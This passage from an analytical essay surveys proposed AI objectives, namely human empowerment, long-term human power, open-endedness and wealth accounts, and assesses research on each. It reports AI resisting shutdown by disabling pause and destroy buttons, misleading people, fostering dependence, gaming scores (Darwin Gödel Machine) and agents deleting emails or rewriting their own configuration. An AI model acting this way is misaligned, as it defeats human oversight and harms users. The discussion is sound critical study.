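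All these projects use approximations because empowerment is hard to compute. An AI has to find the most informative mixture of actions, then repeat the search for every state it might reach. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) made the computation practical in larger settings by estimating how many distinct skills an agent can carry out from each state. They trained agents to empower themselves in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. Early in training, the agents learned to make tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appeared.

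Ji and colleagues chose to give the agents credit for controlling their inventory of items. They left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent with full control over its health can also make itself ill.

### Control over things that do not matter

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that with a poor choice of variables, measured empowerment can be higher when a person can't reach any of their goals. An AI sets up a device for a person who has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One arrangement blocks the goals but gives the person seven working switches unrelated to them. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different histories, or 9 bits. The other arrangement disables the switches but lets the person reach one of the four goals at the first, second or third step, or reach none. That allows 13 histories, or 3.70 bits.

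An AI that maximised empowerment would choose the switches, leaving the person unable to achieve any goal. Adding switches or steps can make the gap arbitrarily large.

Empowerment also doesn't measure whether people get what they were trying for. If somebody secretly swapped the signs on the four doors, empowerment would still be 2.32 bits, although anyone who followed the signs would end up in the wrong place. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite earlier work on the same problem in assistive devices, where shuffling the keys doesn't change how much information passes from commands to results.

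They built these examples to make the measure fail. Empowerment did better in 50,000 randomly generated situations without useless switches or swapped signs, but it still ranked only about four in five pairs the same way as a score based on attainable goals.

### From single goals to long-term human power

Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an objective that counts attainable goals instead. Their second paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), derives a similar objective from explicit axioms. Both draw on Sen's idea of capability. The AI starts from a wide set of possible goals and a model of how a person would pursue each one, without trying to learn anyone's actual goal.

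The AI first calculates C, the chance that a person would attain a given goal if they pursued it, with a small deduction for delay. If each step costs 1%, a goal that is certain to take three steps has a C of 0.99³ ≈ 0.97. Individual power, I, combines these values across all the possible goals:

I = log₂ Σ C²

Squaring C favours reliable options. Someone who can bring about either of two outcomes with certainty has a power of log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them, can reach each outcome with a probability of at most one half, so their power is log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. An AI that maximised I would also avoid the useless switches, because every C is 0 when the goals are blocked.

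The AI then combines the power of different people into aggregate power, P:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−I)

Two people with 1 bit each give P = −log₂(½ + ½) = 0. If one has 0 bits and the other has 3, they have more bits in total, but P = −log₂(1 + ⅛) ≈ −0.17. P would stay below 0 however much the second person gained, so no gain for one can make up for taking away the other's last choice between two options.

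This protection is much weaker in larger groups. Suppose three people have 1 bit each, and an AI takes away one person's choice and gives each of the others five options instead of two. The sum in the formula falls from 1.5 to 1.4, so P rises. In the general formula, a parameter ξ multiplies I and sets how strongly the AI avoids inequality. Heitzig and Potham prove that the loss of one person's last bit can't be outweighed by any gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 others who start with 1 bit each. With the ξ of 1 they used in 2025, this covers gains to just one other person. Covering gains to a million others would take a ξ of about 20.

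Long-term power, L, applies the same kind of formula to time and to uncertainty. In a simple version without discounting, two periods with a P of 1 score −log₂(½ + ½) = 0, while a period at 0 followed by one at 2 scores −log₂(1 + ¼) ≈ −0.32. The AI therefore has a reason not to put people through a bad decade to give them a better one later. Similarly, it prefers a certain result to a gamble with the same average.

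Finally, the AI chooses its action at random, with odds that favour higher L. If the parameter β is 5, an action that is better by one bit is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely to be chosen. Heitzig and Potham prefer this soft maximisation because their measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power.

### What such an AI would do

In one of Heitzig and Potham's toy models, the AI decides how many options to offer someone who sometimes picks the wrong one. Suppose this person picks the right option 60% of the time from a menu of 6, but only 28% of the time from a menu of 20. The menu of 6 gives them 1.09 bits of power and the menu of 20 gives them 0.65, so the AI offers about 6. An AI that maximised Klyubin's empowerment would offer as many as possible.

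The AI also asks people to confirm their orders. In the example, a person makes a mistake 10% of the time and each step of delay lowers C by 1%. If the AI obeys the first order, the person's C is 0.89. If the person has to state the choice twice, C rises to 0.964. Requiring a third statement lowers it slightly to 0.958, because the person has more chances to make a mistake and have to start again. The AI therefore asks for one confirmation and then obeys. It would also make binding promises about its own behaviour, since people can plan better when they know what it will do.

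The results on switching the AI off are less reassuring. In the model, the AI has a pause button and a destroy button, and it can disable either one. Each working button adds a bit to a person's power, because the person might want to pause or destroy the AI. But the AI's help also adds to that power, and the person loses this help while the AI is paused. If a person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it, the AI leaves the pause button working only if the chance that the person will press it at any step is below about 1 in 11. The AI disables the destroy button unless it thinks the person is very unlikely to press it.

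The AI would disable its pause button if it expected people to press it more often than a cutoff, which is roughly one divided by the number of bits that the AI's help is worth. If the help were worth 100 bits, the cutoff would be about one press in 100 steps. The cutoff falls as the help becomes more valuable, so people would have less control over a more helpful AI.

Heitzig and Potham list other effects that might be unwelcome:

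- The AI might mislead people about one another. In a drought, for example, it could tell each household that the others were saving water, if they would only save when they believed this.
- It might gain more power than it gives. If it does research and shares all its findings, some may be useful only to the AI because no human can understand them.

They are unsure whether these effects, or the AI's refusal to be destroyed, are undesirable, because each occurs only when it raises aggregate human power. This defence depends on the AI having measured human power correctly. People need an off switch mainly for cases where it hasn't, so designers would have to prevent the AI from interfering with the switch.

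These predictions come from theory and very small models. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham also trained an AI in a small grid with one simulated person behind a locked door. In all five runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, even though it didn't know where the person wanted to go. They have announced a companion paper on estimating the measure at a larger scale and testing the approach.

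### When helping one person harms another

An assistant that works for one person may take options away from somebody else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this in simulated 5-by-5 grids. Each grid contained a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each headed for a goal, which reappeared elsewhere once they reached it. The assistant could move boxes and earned reward only for helping the user.

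The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to work out the user's goal and help with it. They compared the bystander's empowerment with its level when the assistant acted at random. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
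|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants caused these losses in several ways. Some pushed a box towards the bystander's goal, could not pull it back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Others left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing the bystander would not have helped the user. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user.

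More capable assistants sometimes did less harm. Among those that maximised empowerment, the rate of harm fell from 56% to 31% when they could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants had more ways to help the user and so got in the bystander's way less often.

They attribute the contrast between 27% and 96% to how each assistant treats the bystander's movements. An assistant pursuing the user's inferred goal may treat them as interference and stop them. The empowerment calculation assumes that the bystander moves at random, so an assistant using it already allows for those movements and gains less by freezing anyone. If this is right, the lower figure depends partly on that simplifying assumption, and an assistant with a better model of the bystander might behave differently.

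The rows are also hard to compare because giving the random assistant more abilities changes the baseline. A random assistant that can freeze people will presumably sometimes freeze the bystander, which makes it easier for a trained assistant to look harmless by comparison. The percentages measure how often bystanders lost empowerment, but not how much they lost. And the simulated people followed fixed rules, whereas real bystanders might object or find a workaround.

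Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where an assistant working only for the user had harmed the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But users reached their goals less often. The sum weights both people equally, which was an arbitrary choice, and it still lets the assistant trade one person's loss for another's gain.

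### Which goals and which people count

Heitzig and Potham's measure includes everyone, but it still depends on the set of possible goals. Each goal has the same weight, so the result changes with how finely somebody divides the goals. Suppose the set contains 100 flavours of ice cream and one visit to a doctor, and a person can have any of them. Losing the doctor lowers I from log₂ 101 to log₂ 100, a drop of about 0.014 bits, and adding one flavour would reverse it.

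Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this kind of distortion. They suggest treating every state in the AI's world model as a goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list. But somebody must still decide how much detail the model contains. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that if the AI has any say in that decision, it can game the choice of goals.

Equal weights also give credit for the ability to do harm, since poisoning a neighbour is one more thing a person might want to do. But a poisoned neighbour has no options left, which lowers P sharply, and the loss lasts, which lowers L. Heitzig and Potham therefore expect the AI to hand over dangerous means only if it thinks the person will most probably not do harm with them, which makes safety depend on how well the AI predicts people.

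The AI makes all these predictions with its own world model. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", in which training produces a model that is convenient but wrong. In the menu example, an AI that was too optimistic about people's ability to choose might calculate that 19 options were best and offer those instead of 6. The person's real power would then fall from 1.09 bits to 0.69. Auditors could catch this particular error by tracking how often people get what they wanted.

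Making people dependent on the AI can also raise the score, because I includes everything people can do with the AI's help. A town that had forgotten how to run its own water supply could score very well while the AI ran it. To discourage this, Heitzig and Potham suggest that the AI should assume a small chance at every step that it will break down or turn against people. Auditors could also calculate what people could do with the AI switched off.

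People sometimes give up options on purpose, as when they marry, have a child or sell a business. A contributor to the forum discussion *questions about value lock in paternalism and empowerment* calls this a large caveat, but expects that most such choices convert one kind of option into another. Heitzig and Potham's objective partly addresses this, because a goal adds to a person's power only if the AI lets them attain it. But the AI also has a reason to delay anything irreversible, since the person keeps the choice while they wait. Asking someone once to confirm the sale of their house is helpful, but an AI with this objective could keep asking for a year.

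Another problem is that P falls whenever a person is added, even if nobody else loses anything, because each person adds a positive term to the sum in its formula. Doubling a population while keeping everyone's power the same lowers P by exactly 1 bit. If the AI counted newborn children, it would have a reason to prevent births. If it stopped counting people when they died, it would also have a reason to let the least powerful die. The formula is safer if it covers a fixed group of people and still counts the dead as having no options. Heitzig and Potham expect an AI operating on a very large scale to raise difficulties over population ethics and over who counts as human.

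### Human power as a limit or a check

These problems are less severe if the AI pursues some other goal and human power is only a constraint. In one version that Heitzig and Potham describe, the AI helps its user but may take an action only if it expects long-term human power to be at least as high as if today's level lasted forever. The AI would then get no reward for useless switches, though it could still use them to offset a real loss of power if the set of goals included flipping them. The constraint may also be impossible to meet, for example during a natural disaster that will reduce people's options whatever the AI does. Because it applies to aggregate power, it would also let a large group's gains outweigh one person's losses unless ξ were very high.

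Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a check that uses records of real interactions instead of the AI's predictions. Let p be the share of interactions in which people attain the goal they are pursuing, and q the chance that an interaction satisfies a goal picked at random. The check calculates

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The result is a lower bound, in bits, on how much the outcomes depend on what people were trying to do. Suppose there are ten possible goals and q is 10%. The result is 1.97 bits if people succeed 80% of the time and 0.74 bits if they succeed 50% of the time. It is also positive when people succeed less often than chance, so auditors need to look at p and q as well.

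Ruiz-Serra and colleagues intend this check for monitoring, not as a reward. Monitoring still requires a record of what people were trying to do. The proof also assumes that people pursue every goal equally often. An AI could break that assumption by persuading people to want only what was easy to provide. Their success rate could then stay high while they attempted less and less.

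## Open-endedness: measuring the continuing production of new things

An AI can count people's options only if its model of the world includes them. No model of the world made in 1800 could have included a telephone call or a course of antibiotics. Some people therefore judge a civilization by whether it keeps producing things that nobody foresaw, a property that researchers call open-endedness. But most things that have never existed are not worth having, and a powerful AI could produce endless new things of that kind.

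### Why continued discovery might count as progress

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that progress consists of creating better explanations and need never stop. New problems are unavoidable and often unpredictable, but people can solve them if they keep learning. On this view, a rich and contented society that stopped making discoveries would be in danger, because it would eventually face an epidemic or a change in climate it did not understand.

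In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) apply this reasoning to AI. They argue that a system that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks must make its own discoveries. It will probably have to propose ideas and test them, as scientists do, because records seldom show how people arrived at their inventions.

The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman value new and interesting things because nobody can predict which of them will lead to further discoveries or inventions. Engineers developed vacuum tubes for radio and telephones, for example, and the tubes later made electronic computers possible.

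In both arguments, discovery is valuable largely because of what it lets people do later. That is a good reason to want discovery to continue, but not to maximize it at the expense of the people it is supposed to help.

### Novelty and learnability

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness from an observer's point of view. A system produces a sequence of *artifacts*, which can be anything from aircraft designs to scientific papers. The observer studies them in order and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the average error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

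- *Novelty*: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). Wherever the observer stops learning, a still more surprising artifact lies further ahead.
- *Learnability*: for every t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Seeing more of the sequence makes any given later artifact easier to predict.

Coin tosses illustrate the conditions. Suppose the observer knows what kind of system produces the sequence and measures error in bits, so each toss the observer cannot predict adds 1 bit to the error.

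| What the system produces | Error on artifact 4 after seeing 1 | Error on artifact 5 after seeing 1 | Error on artifact 5 after seeing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition: H, H, H, H, H | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise, a new toss each time: H, T, T, H, T | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A growing record: H, HT, HTT, HTTH, HTTHT | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Novelty requires the error to rise for some more distant artifact, and learnability requires it to fall as the observer sees more. Repetition and noise fail both conditions because the observer's error on them never changes. An observer who did not know the coin was fair would learn from the noise at first, but would soon have nothing left to learn. Hughes and colleagues also describe a television that keeps switching to random, unrelated channels. Each switch may surprise the viewer, but past channels don't help predict the next one, so the sequence is novel without being learnable.

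The growing record meets both conditions, although it is only a list of coin tosses. Hughes and colleagues answer that the choice of ℓ in their definition expresses what the observer finds interesting, so someone who does not care about coin tosses would not count errors in predicting them. But then the formula can only be used to check whether discoveries continue once somebody has decided what counts, not to decide which discoveries are worth making.

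The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. A machine that designed aircraft might be open-ended for an engineering student, while a mouse could learn nothing from it and an alien expert might find nothing new in it. Whether a system seems open-ended also depends on how long the observer watches it. AdA, a 2023 agent that learned to play games in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, kept acquiring surprising skills for about a month of training and then levelled off. A language model trained on a fixed body of text is not open-ended for anyone who has fully learned the patterns in that text, though no human could do so.

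Researchers in artificial life, who simulate evolution on computers, had been looking for similar measures since the early 1990s. Mark Bedau's *evolutionary activity statistics* credit each component of an evolving system, such as a gene or a species, for as long as it persists, so a mutation that dies out at once adds almost nothing. A later method, persistence filtering, also uses the number of generations an organism has lasted. Survival is a sensible sign of usefulness where useless things die out, but it would be a poor one in a world where an AI decided what survived, because the AI could keep worthless novelties going forever.

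### Novelty search in a maze

Lehman and Stanley made novelty the objective of an algorithm called *novelty search*. It scores each new behaviour by its average distance from the most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones, regardless of how well it performs. If the two nearest are at distances of 3 and 5, the score is 4. The algorithm then makes altered copies of the highest scorers and repeats the process.

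They tested it on simulated robots that had to find their way through mazes. The mazes had dead ends that brought a robot close to the goal without letting it through. One version of the search rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, another rewarded them for finishing where no robot had finished before, and a third rewarded them at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

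| Maze | Rewarding closeness | Rewarding novelty | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

In the hard maze, a robot had to move well away from the goal before it could get there. The search that selected for closeness to the goal kept robots that had gone into dead ends and discarded those that had started on the right route, so it did no better than chance. Novelty search soon ran out of new places to finish in the dead ends and moved on to other parts of the maze.

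When the maze had no outer walls, a robot could earn endless credit by wandering into empty space in slightly different directions, and novelty search did not do significantly better than a search that rewarded closeness to the goal. Inside the walls, robots had to learn to steer to get anywhere new. The case without outer walls is more worrying for anyone who wants to reward novelty in the real world. An economy or a science has few comparable constraints, since there is no limit to the number of slightly different products or papers.

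Novelty search would also have continued past the solution if the researchers had not checked whether each robot had reached the goal.

### Whether ambitious goals mislead

Stanley and Lehman drew a general argument against ambitious objectives from results like these. The stepping stones to a distant goal often do not resemble the goal, so a search that rewards resemblance will discard them. In 1800, a government that wanted as much calculation as possible would probably have trained more clerks, and it would have had no reason to support the research on electricity that eventually led to computers.

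More evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. *NOVELEAT*, a paper on combining novelty search with objectives, reports that Stanley and Brian Woolley tried to evolve users' pictures again with the finished picture as the goal. The results never reached the sophistication of the originals. However, this goal was stricter than most measures of progress would be, because the search had to reproduce one particular picture, whereas a country can raise its life expectancy in many ways.

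The argument counts against an objective only if reaching it requires the score to fall for a long time first. The medium maze also had misleading dead ends, but rewarding closeness solved it every time, though it took about three times as many trials as novelty search. Remote goals are more likely to require a long fall, but many of the goals that governments set do not. A health ministry that wants more children vaccinated can open a clinic and see within months whether it helped.

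Searches can also fail because the goal is too coarse. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) reports that splitting the objective into parts and selecting candidates on the separate parts makes deceptive problems solvable, even without an explicit reward for diversity.

A more capable AI would also be harder to mislead. The robots' search had no map, so it judged each robot only by where it finished. An AI with an accurate map would see that it had to move away from the goal to reach it. The argument is therefore strongest where nobody has a map, as in much basic research. It has limits even there, since by September 2026 AI systems had solved major mathematical problems that people had set as goals long before. But these systems had learned from a vast body of earlier mathematics, which supplied many of the stepping stones.

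Stanley and Lehman argue that aiming at a high score may prevent anyone from reaching it. This worry differs from the one about incomplete measures, which cause harm when an optimizer succeeds in reaching a high score.

The argument does, however, affect constraints. If a rule had forbidden the robots to move further from the goal, they could not have solved the hard maze. Similarly, a rule that no indicator of progress may ever fall could prevent a society from spending less on consumption for ten years to develop a new source of energy. Setting floors at the level of serious deprivation, rather than at today's level, would allow such temporary declines. An audit allows even more flexibility, because auditors can ask why an indicator fell before they decide whether to object.

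### From novelty to interestingness

Later algorithms selected for quality as well as novelty. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015, sorts candidates into a grid by features that the designers choose and keeps the best candidate in each cell. With walking robots, the grid might record height and number of legs, and each cell would hold the fastest robot of that type. A slow six-legged robot survives if no other six-legged robot of its height is faster, and one of its descendants may become the fastest robot in the whole grid.

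POET, a system from 2019, generated new problems as well as new solutions. It created obstacle courses, paired each with an agent, and sometimes moved agents between courses. Some agents eventually mastered courses that agents trained directly on them could not. But POET could vary its courses only in ways its designers had provided for, so it would run out of new ones once its agents could handle every type of terrain.

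Other researchers rewarded agents for curiosity, measured by how badly they predicted what they saw next. This works until the agent finds something unpredictable. Static on a television screen always produces large prediction errors, so a curious agent may stop exploring and watch it forever. Hughes and colleagues trace this *noisy TV problem* to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991 and by Yuri Burda and others in 2018. One remedy is to estimate how much of the error is due to chance and subtract it. Another is to reward *learning progress*, which is how quickly the agent's predictions improve, since no agent gets better at predicting static.

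Learning progress also has a weakness, because an agent can keep improving at trivial things. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that keeps arranging cutlery in slightly new ways. The paper notes that earlier attempts to define interestingness by a formula ran into Goodhart's law, with agents producing superficially different solutions that met the definition but had no other merit. OMNI instead uses a language model to judge what is interesting, because the model was trained on a great deal of text about what people find interesting or boring.

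They tested this in a version of Crafter, the survival game that Ji and colleagues also used, with the need to survive removed. The game had 15 tasks that the researchers considered interesting, such as making a pickaxe. They added 90 boring variations, such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of six, and 1,023 tasks that were impossible for the agent. When the language model classed a task as boring, the agent became a thousand times less likely to practise it, but could still do so. The table gives the median results of ten runs.

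| How the agent chose what to practise | Tasks learned, of 105 possible | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress, with the language model's advice | 82 | 14 |

The advised agent did better even when the boring tasks counted, perhaps because an agent that can make a pickaxe has already learned to collect wood. The language model's advice was almost as useful as a perfect list of the interesting tasks. But this was an easy test of taste, because the researchers had created the boring tasks mostly by changing a number, and almost anyone could have spotted them. Telling a trivial scientific paper from an odd but important one is much harder.

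In another experiment, GPT-4 invented tasks for a robot in a virtual kitchen and wrote the code that checked whether the robot had completed them. The robot learned more tasks this way than when a program generated tasks at random. The possible tasks were unlimited, so Zhang and colleagues could test only on those that had come up in training. A method that proposes easier tasks may look better on such a test. A stronger optimizer that set its own tasks and checked its own results could deliberately propose easy ones to raise its score.

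Open-ended systems are now usually built on language models. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) describes recent ones that write programs, do scientific research or build up libraries of skills over long periods with little human involvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 coding system that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of the results, reportedly gamed some of its own scores. The computation these systems need can be large and hard to predict. FunSearch, an earlier system that evolves programs, needed about a million iterations to find a useful new method for packing items into bins.

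### What a maximizer would produce

Open-endedness is judged relative to an observer, so an AI told to maximise it would need to know who the observer is. People are the obvious choice, but they learn slowly and forget. Hughes and colleagues give the example of someone reading ever harder encyclopedia articles. Once the reader starts forgetting the early ones, reading more no longer makes later articles easier to understand, so the series stops being learnable for that reader. A machine with a larger memory could keep learning for much longer. If the AI could choose its observer, it would have a strong reason to pick such a machine, perhaps a copy of itself, and to stop explaining anything to humans, and the world with the highest score might then contain no people.

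For this reason, Hughes and colleagues insist that human observers must come first on safety. They also require ℓ to be fixed without knowledge of the system, so that nobody can call a system open-ended by choosing a convenient standard afterwards. These rules help, but they leave another loophole, because what is new to people depends on what they already know. An AI credited with every discovery that surprised the public could withhold its results and release them one at a time, or destroy a library and slowly republish its contents.

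Neither condition distinguishes a vaccine from a poison, so a series of increasingly dangerous chemicals could be both surprising and instructive. MAP-Elites has the same flaw if somebody sorts new chemicals by toxicity, because the algorithm would search for chemicals to fill the most toxic cells along with the rest. Testing a bad idea in a simulated maze uses a few seconds of computing time, but novelty search would be worse as a way of governing, since the policies that no country has tried include many that people rejected for good reasons.

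Open-endedness is therefore a poor objective for an AI with power over the real world. Using a language model to filter out what is boring doesn't solve the problem, because harmful things are often very interesting. The definition is more useful in an audit. Hughes and colleagues point out that open-endedness can be tested experimentally once the observer is fixed. Auditors could give researchers a set of recent AI discoveries, ask them to predict the results of later ones, and see whether their predictions improved. If the predictions did not improve, people would have stopped learning from the AI, even if it was still making discoveries.

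### Creativity and control

Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman raised the safety problem in 2020. According to Sheth and colleagues, they saw a tension between creativity and control. A system can produce something unexpected only if its designer doesn't specify the output exactly, but the designer may then not like the result.

Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety and open-endedness partly require the same thing. If people cannot understand what a system produces, they cannot supervise it, and the system is no longer open-ended for them. They treat human understanding and guidance as minimum requirements for any open-ended system worth building. They admit that nobody knows how to steer such a system toward a goal without losing the open-endedness. Without guidance, a system working in a field as broad as mathematics might end up producing obscure theorems.

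This answer covers only part of the danger. People could understand each step perfectly well and still not want what it makes possible.

Sheth and colleagues are more pessimistic. They express risk as the harm an observer expects from a future artifact, given what the observer has seen so far. Even if an evaluator finds the risk from today's artifacts acceptable, later ones may exceed the acceptable level. Sheth and colleagues argue that the novelty condition worsens this problem because later artifacts keep getting harder to predict.

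However, the novelty condition applies to an observer who has stopped learning. In the growing record of coin tosses, an observer who has seen only the first artifact is missing 99 tosses of the hundredth, while one who has seen every artifact so far is missing only one toss of the next. Evaluators who review each step before the system takes another may therefore face only modest surprises. Sheth and colleagues similarly propose *complexity budgets*, which limit how much each artifact may differ from the last. Waiting for reviewers does slow the system down.

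They describe this trade-off as an "impossible triangle" of speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two must worsen the third. That is probably right if oversight methods stay the same, but it is too strong as a general law. Better oversight could improve safety without reducing speed or novelty, and much of their paper recommends research on how to achieve this.

Their recent examples involve OpenClaw, a widely used AI agent. One agent began deleting a user's emails after it had lost an earlier instruction to ask first, and the user could not stop it remotely. Another scheduled a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed for two weeks that its behaviour had changed. Neither agent was searching for novelty, so these incidents are weak evidence about open-endedness itself, but better evidence about long-running agents that can change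 their own instructions, as most open-ended systems would be able to do.

Sheth and colleagues also reply to people who expect groups of agents to develop cooperative habits by themselves. They argue that coordination in controlled settings may not last in freer ones, and that agents can coordinate on harmful behaviour too. Others use open-ended search to make AI safer by generating many different attacks on a model so that developers can fix the weaknesses, which Sheth and colleagues accept is a real benefit. This use also has the least conflict between creativity and control, because the search can run in isolation and its designers want attacks that surprise them.

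A third objection is that too much caution would delay valuable discoveries. But Sheth and colleagues would accept weaker guarantees in art and games. They want slower exploration in fields such as drug discovery, where failures could be severe or irreversible.

### Counting papers

Science already has simple counts of new things, such as the number of papers posted each month on arXiv, a server where researchers share work before peer review. In 2026, AI challenged the usefulness of these counts as measures. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years, then almost doubled again in the next two.

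The number of papers per month has risen enormously, but it is a poor measure of how much science has sped up. Boboris writes that AI tools are helping to drive the increase by making parts of research faster and easier. But the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) warns that AI also makes it very easy to flood arXiv with "boilerplate papers". Such papers are new only in a trivial way, like collecting seven pieces of wood instead of six. The September papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Before AI, the work of writing a paper limited how many one person could produce, so a paper was at least evidence of some effort. AI has largely removed that limit.

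On 1 October arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month as a stopgap. The limit applied only to the person submitting a paper, so large collaborations could take turns, as telescoper noticed. About 42,000 papers still arrived that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), and some of the most prolific authors defended their output. ICLR, a leading AI conference, had similar trouble. It rejected some papers early after a record number of submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Anger at ‘arbitrary’ conference rejections after submissions soar* (2026). The organisers blamed an influx of badly written AI-generated work, and some rejected researchers called the process unfair.

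The biologist Avasthi (2026) objects that much of the growth is real. A scientist with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days instead of months, and the scientist still chooses the question and judges the answer. Avasthi complains that under the cap, the amount of science on record depends on how much time moderators have rather than on how much science people are doing.

Both sides may be right about different papers, and the total doesn't show how many there are of each sort. The cap makes the total even harder to interpret, since a fall could mean fewer boilerplate papers or good papers waiting in a queue. Hughes and colleagues suggest a better test in their example of a student who reads a rival laboratory's papers. The work is learnable if the earlier papers help the student predict the later ones, and novel if some later paper is always more surprising. Auditors could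 try this on a random sample from each field. A hundred near-copies would fail because the student could predict the rest after reading one.

### Counting solved problems

Famous unsolved problems are a much tougher measure than papers. Mathematicians chose them in advance, there are few of them, and a wrong proof doesn't count. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that in September 2026, a week after AI solved one of the biggest of these problems, a group of leading mathematicians objected to the measure itself.

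In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. In the past, a solution was a reliable sign of new insight. Mathematicians would discuss and simplify it over many years until it could appear in a textbook. AI companies that use famous problems as benchmarks can get the answer without that process, and often announce it before anyone has written it up properly. Over 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week.

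The declaration describes Goodhart's law applying to a measure that nobody has falsified. The theorems are true, but proving something is a weaker sign of understanding it than it used to be.

Other mathematicians think the results are a clear advance. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested. Some human proofs run to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. Nguyen argues that a computer-checked proof adds to what mathematicians can use, and that a truth may be worth having even if nobody yet understands why it holds. The second point is clearly right when an engineer needs the result, but it is less convincing for a theorem with no known application, where understanding may be most of what people wanted.

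M. Levent Doğan agrees in the same publication that understanding matters more than results, but blames mathematicians for the incentives. Universities and journals rewarded people for decades for the number of papers they produced, and Doğan finds it odd to complain now that machines can produce them very efficiently.

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, disputes that understanding is every mathematician's goal. Some mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while others mainly want to understand and value solving problems as a means. Gowers thinks mathematics has been better off with both kinds of mathematician. If Gowers is right about these differing goals, no single count could serve as an objective for all mathematicians, because they disagree about what to count.

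Gowers does agree with the declaration that people learn a great deal from problems they fail to solve. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that made later lessons much easier to understand. An AI rewarded for solving problems would get no credit for leaving one open so that a student could learn from it.

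## Wealth accounts and option value: measuring what is left for the future

People can leave later generations forests, power stations, schools, unsolved problems and decisions that nobody has yet made. An AI could raise this year's GDP by using up this inheritance. Wealth accounts would show some of the loss because they add up the assets that remain. Option value would show another part, since it measures what people gain by postponing a choice until they know more.

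### Comprehensive wealth and shadow prices

*Comprehensive wealth* is the value of everything a society can use to support well-being, now or later. It includes produced capital such as roads and machines, human capital such as skills and health, and natural capital such as fish stocks and oil.

To add the value of a forest to the value of a road, a wealth account needs a price for each. Economists use the *shadow price*, which is how much one more unit of an asset would add to the well-being of present and future people. It can differ greatly from the market price. A wetland that prevents floods may be worth far more to people than its land would sell for. Where fishing is uncontrolled, one more boat may do more harm than good, which would make its shadow price negative even though somebody would pay for it.

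Arrow, Dasgupta and colleagues (2012), in *Sustainability and the measurement of wealth*, build on earlier work by Partha Dasgupta and Karl-Göran Mäler. They write V for the well-being of current and future generations, usually with less weight on later years. If K_i is the stock of asset i, its shadow price p_i is the rate at which V rises with K_i. For small changes,

ΔV = Σ p_i ΔK_i

so well-being over time rises exactly when the sum is positive. If a country loses 10 units of forest with a shadow price of 3 and gains 8 machines with a shadow price of 5, the sum is −30 + 40 = 10, and its prospects have improved. The full formula has another term for changes that nobody in the model controls, such as some technical progress.

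The result holds even if the government runs the economy badly, so it can be used in practice. But a positive sum means only that prospects have improved. They may get worse later, for instance if the country runs out of something it cannot replace.

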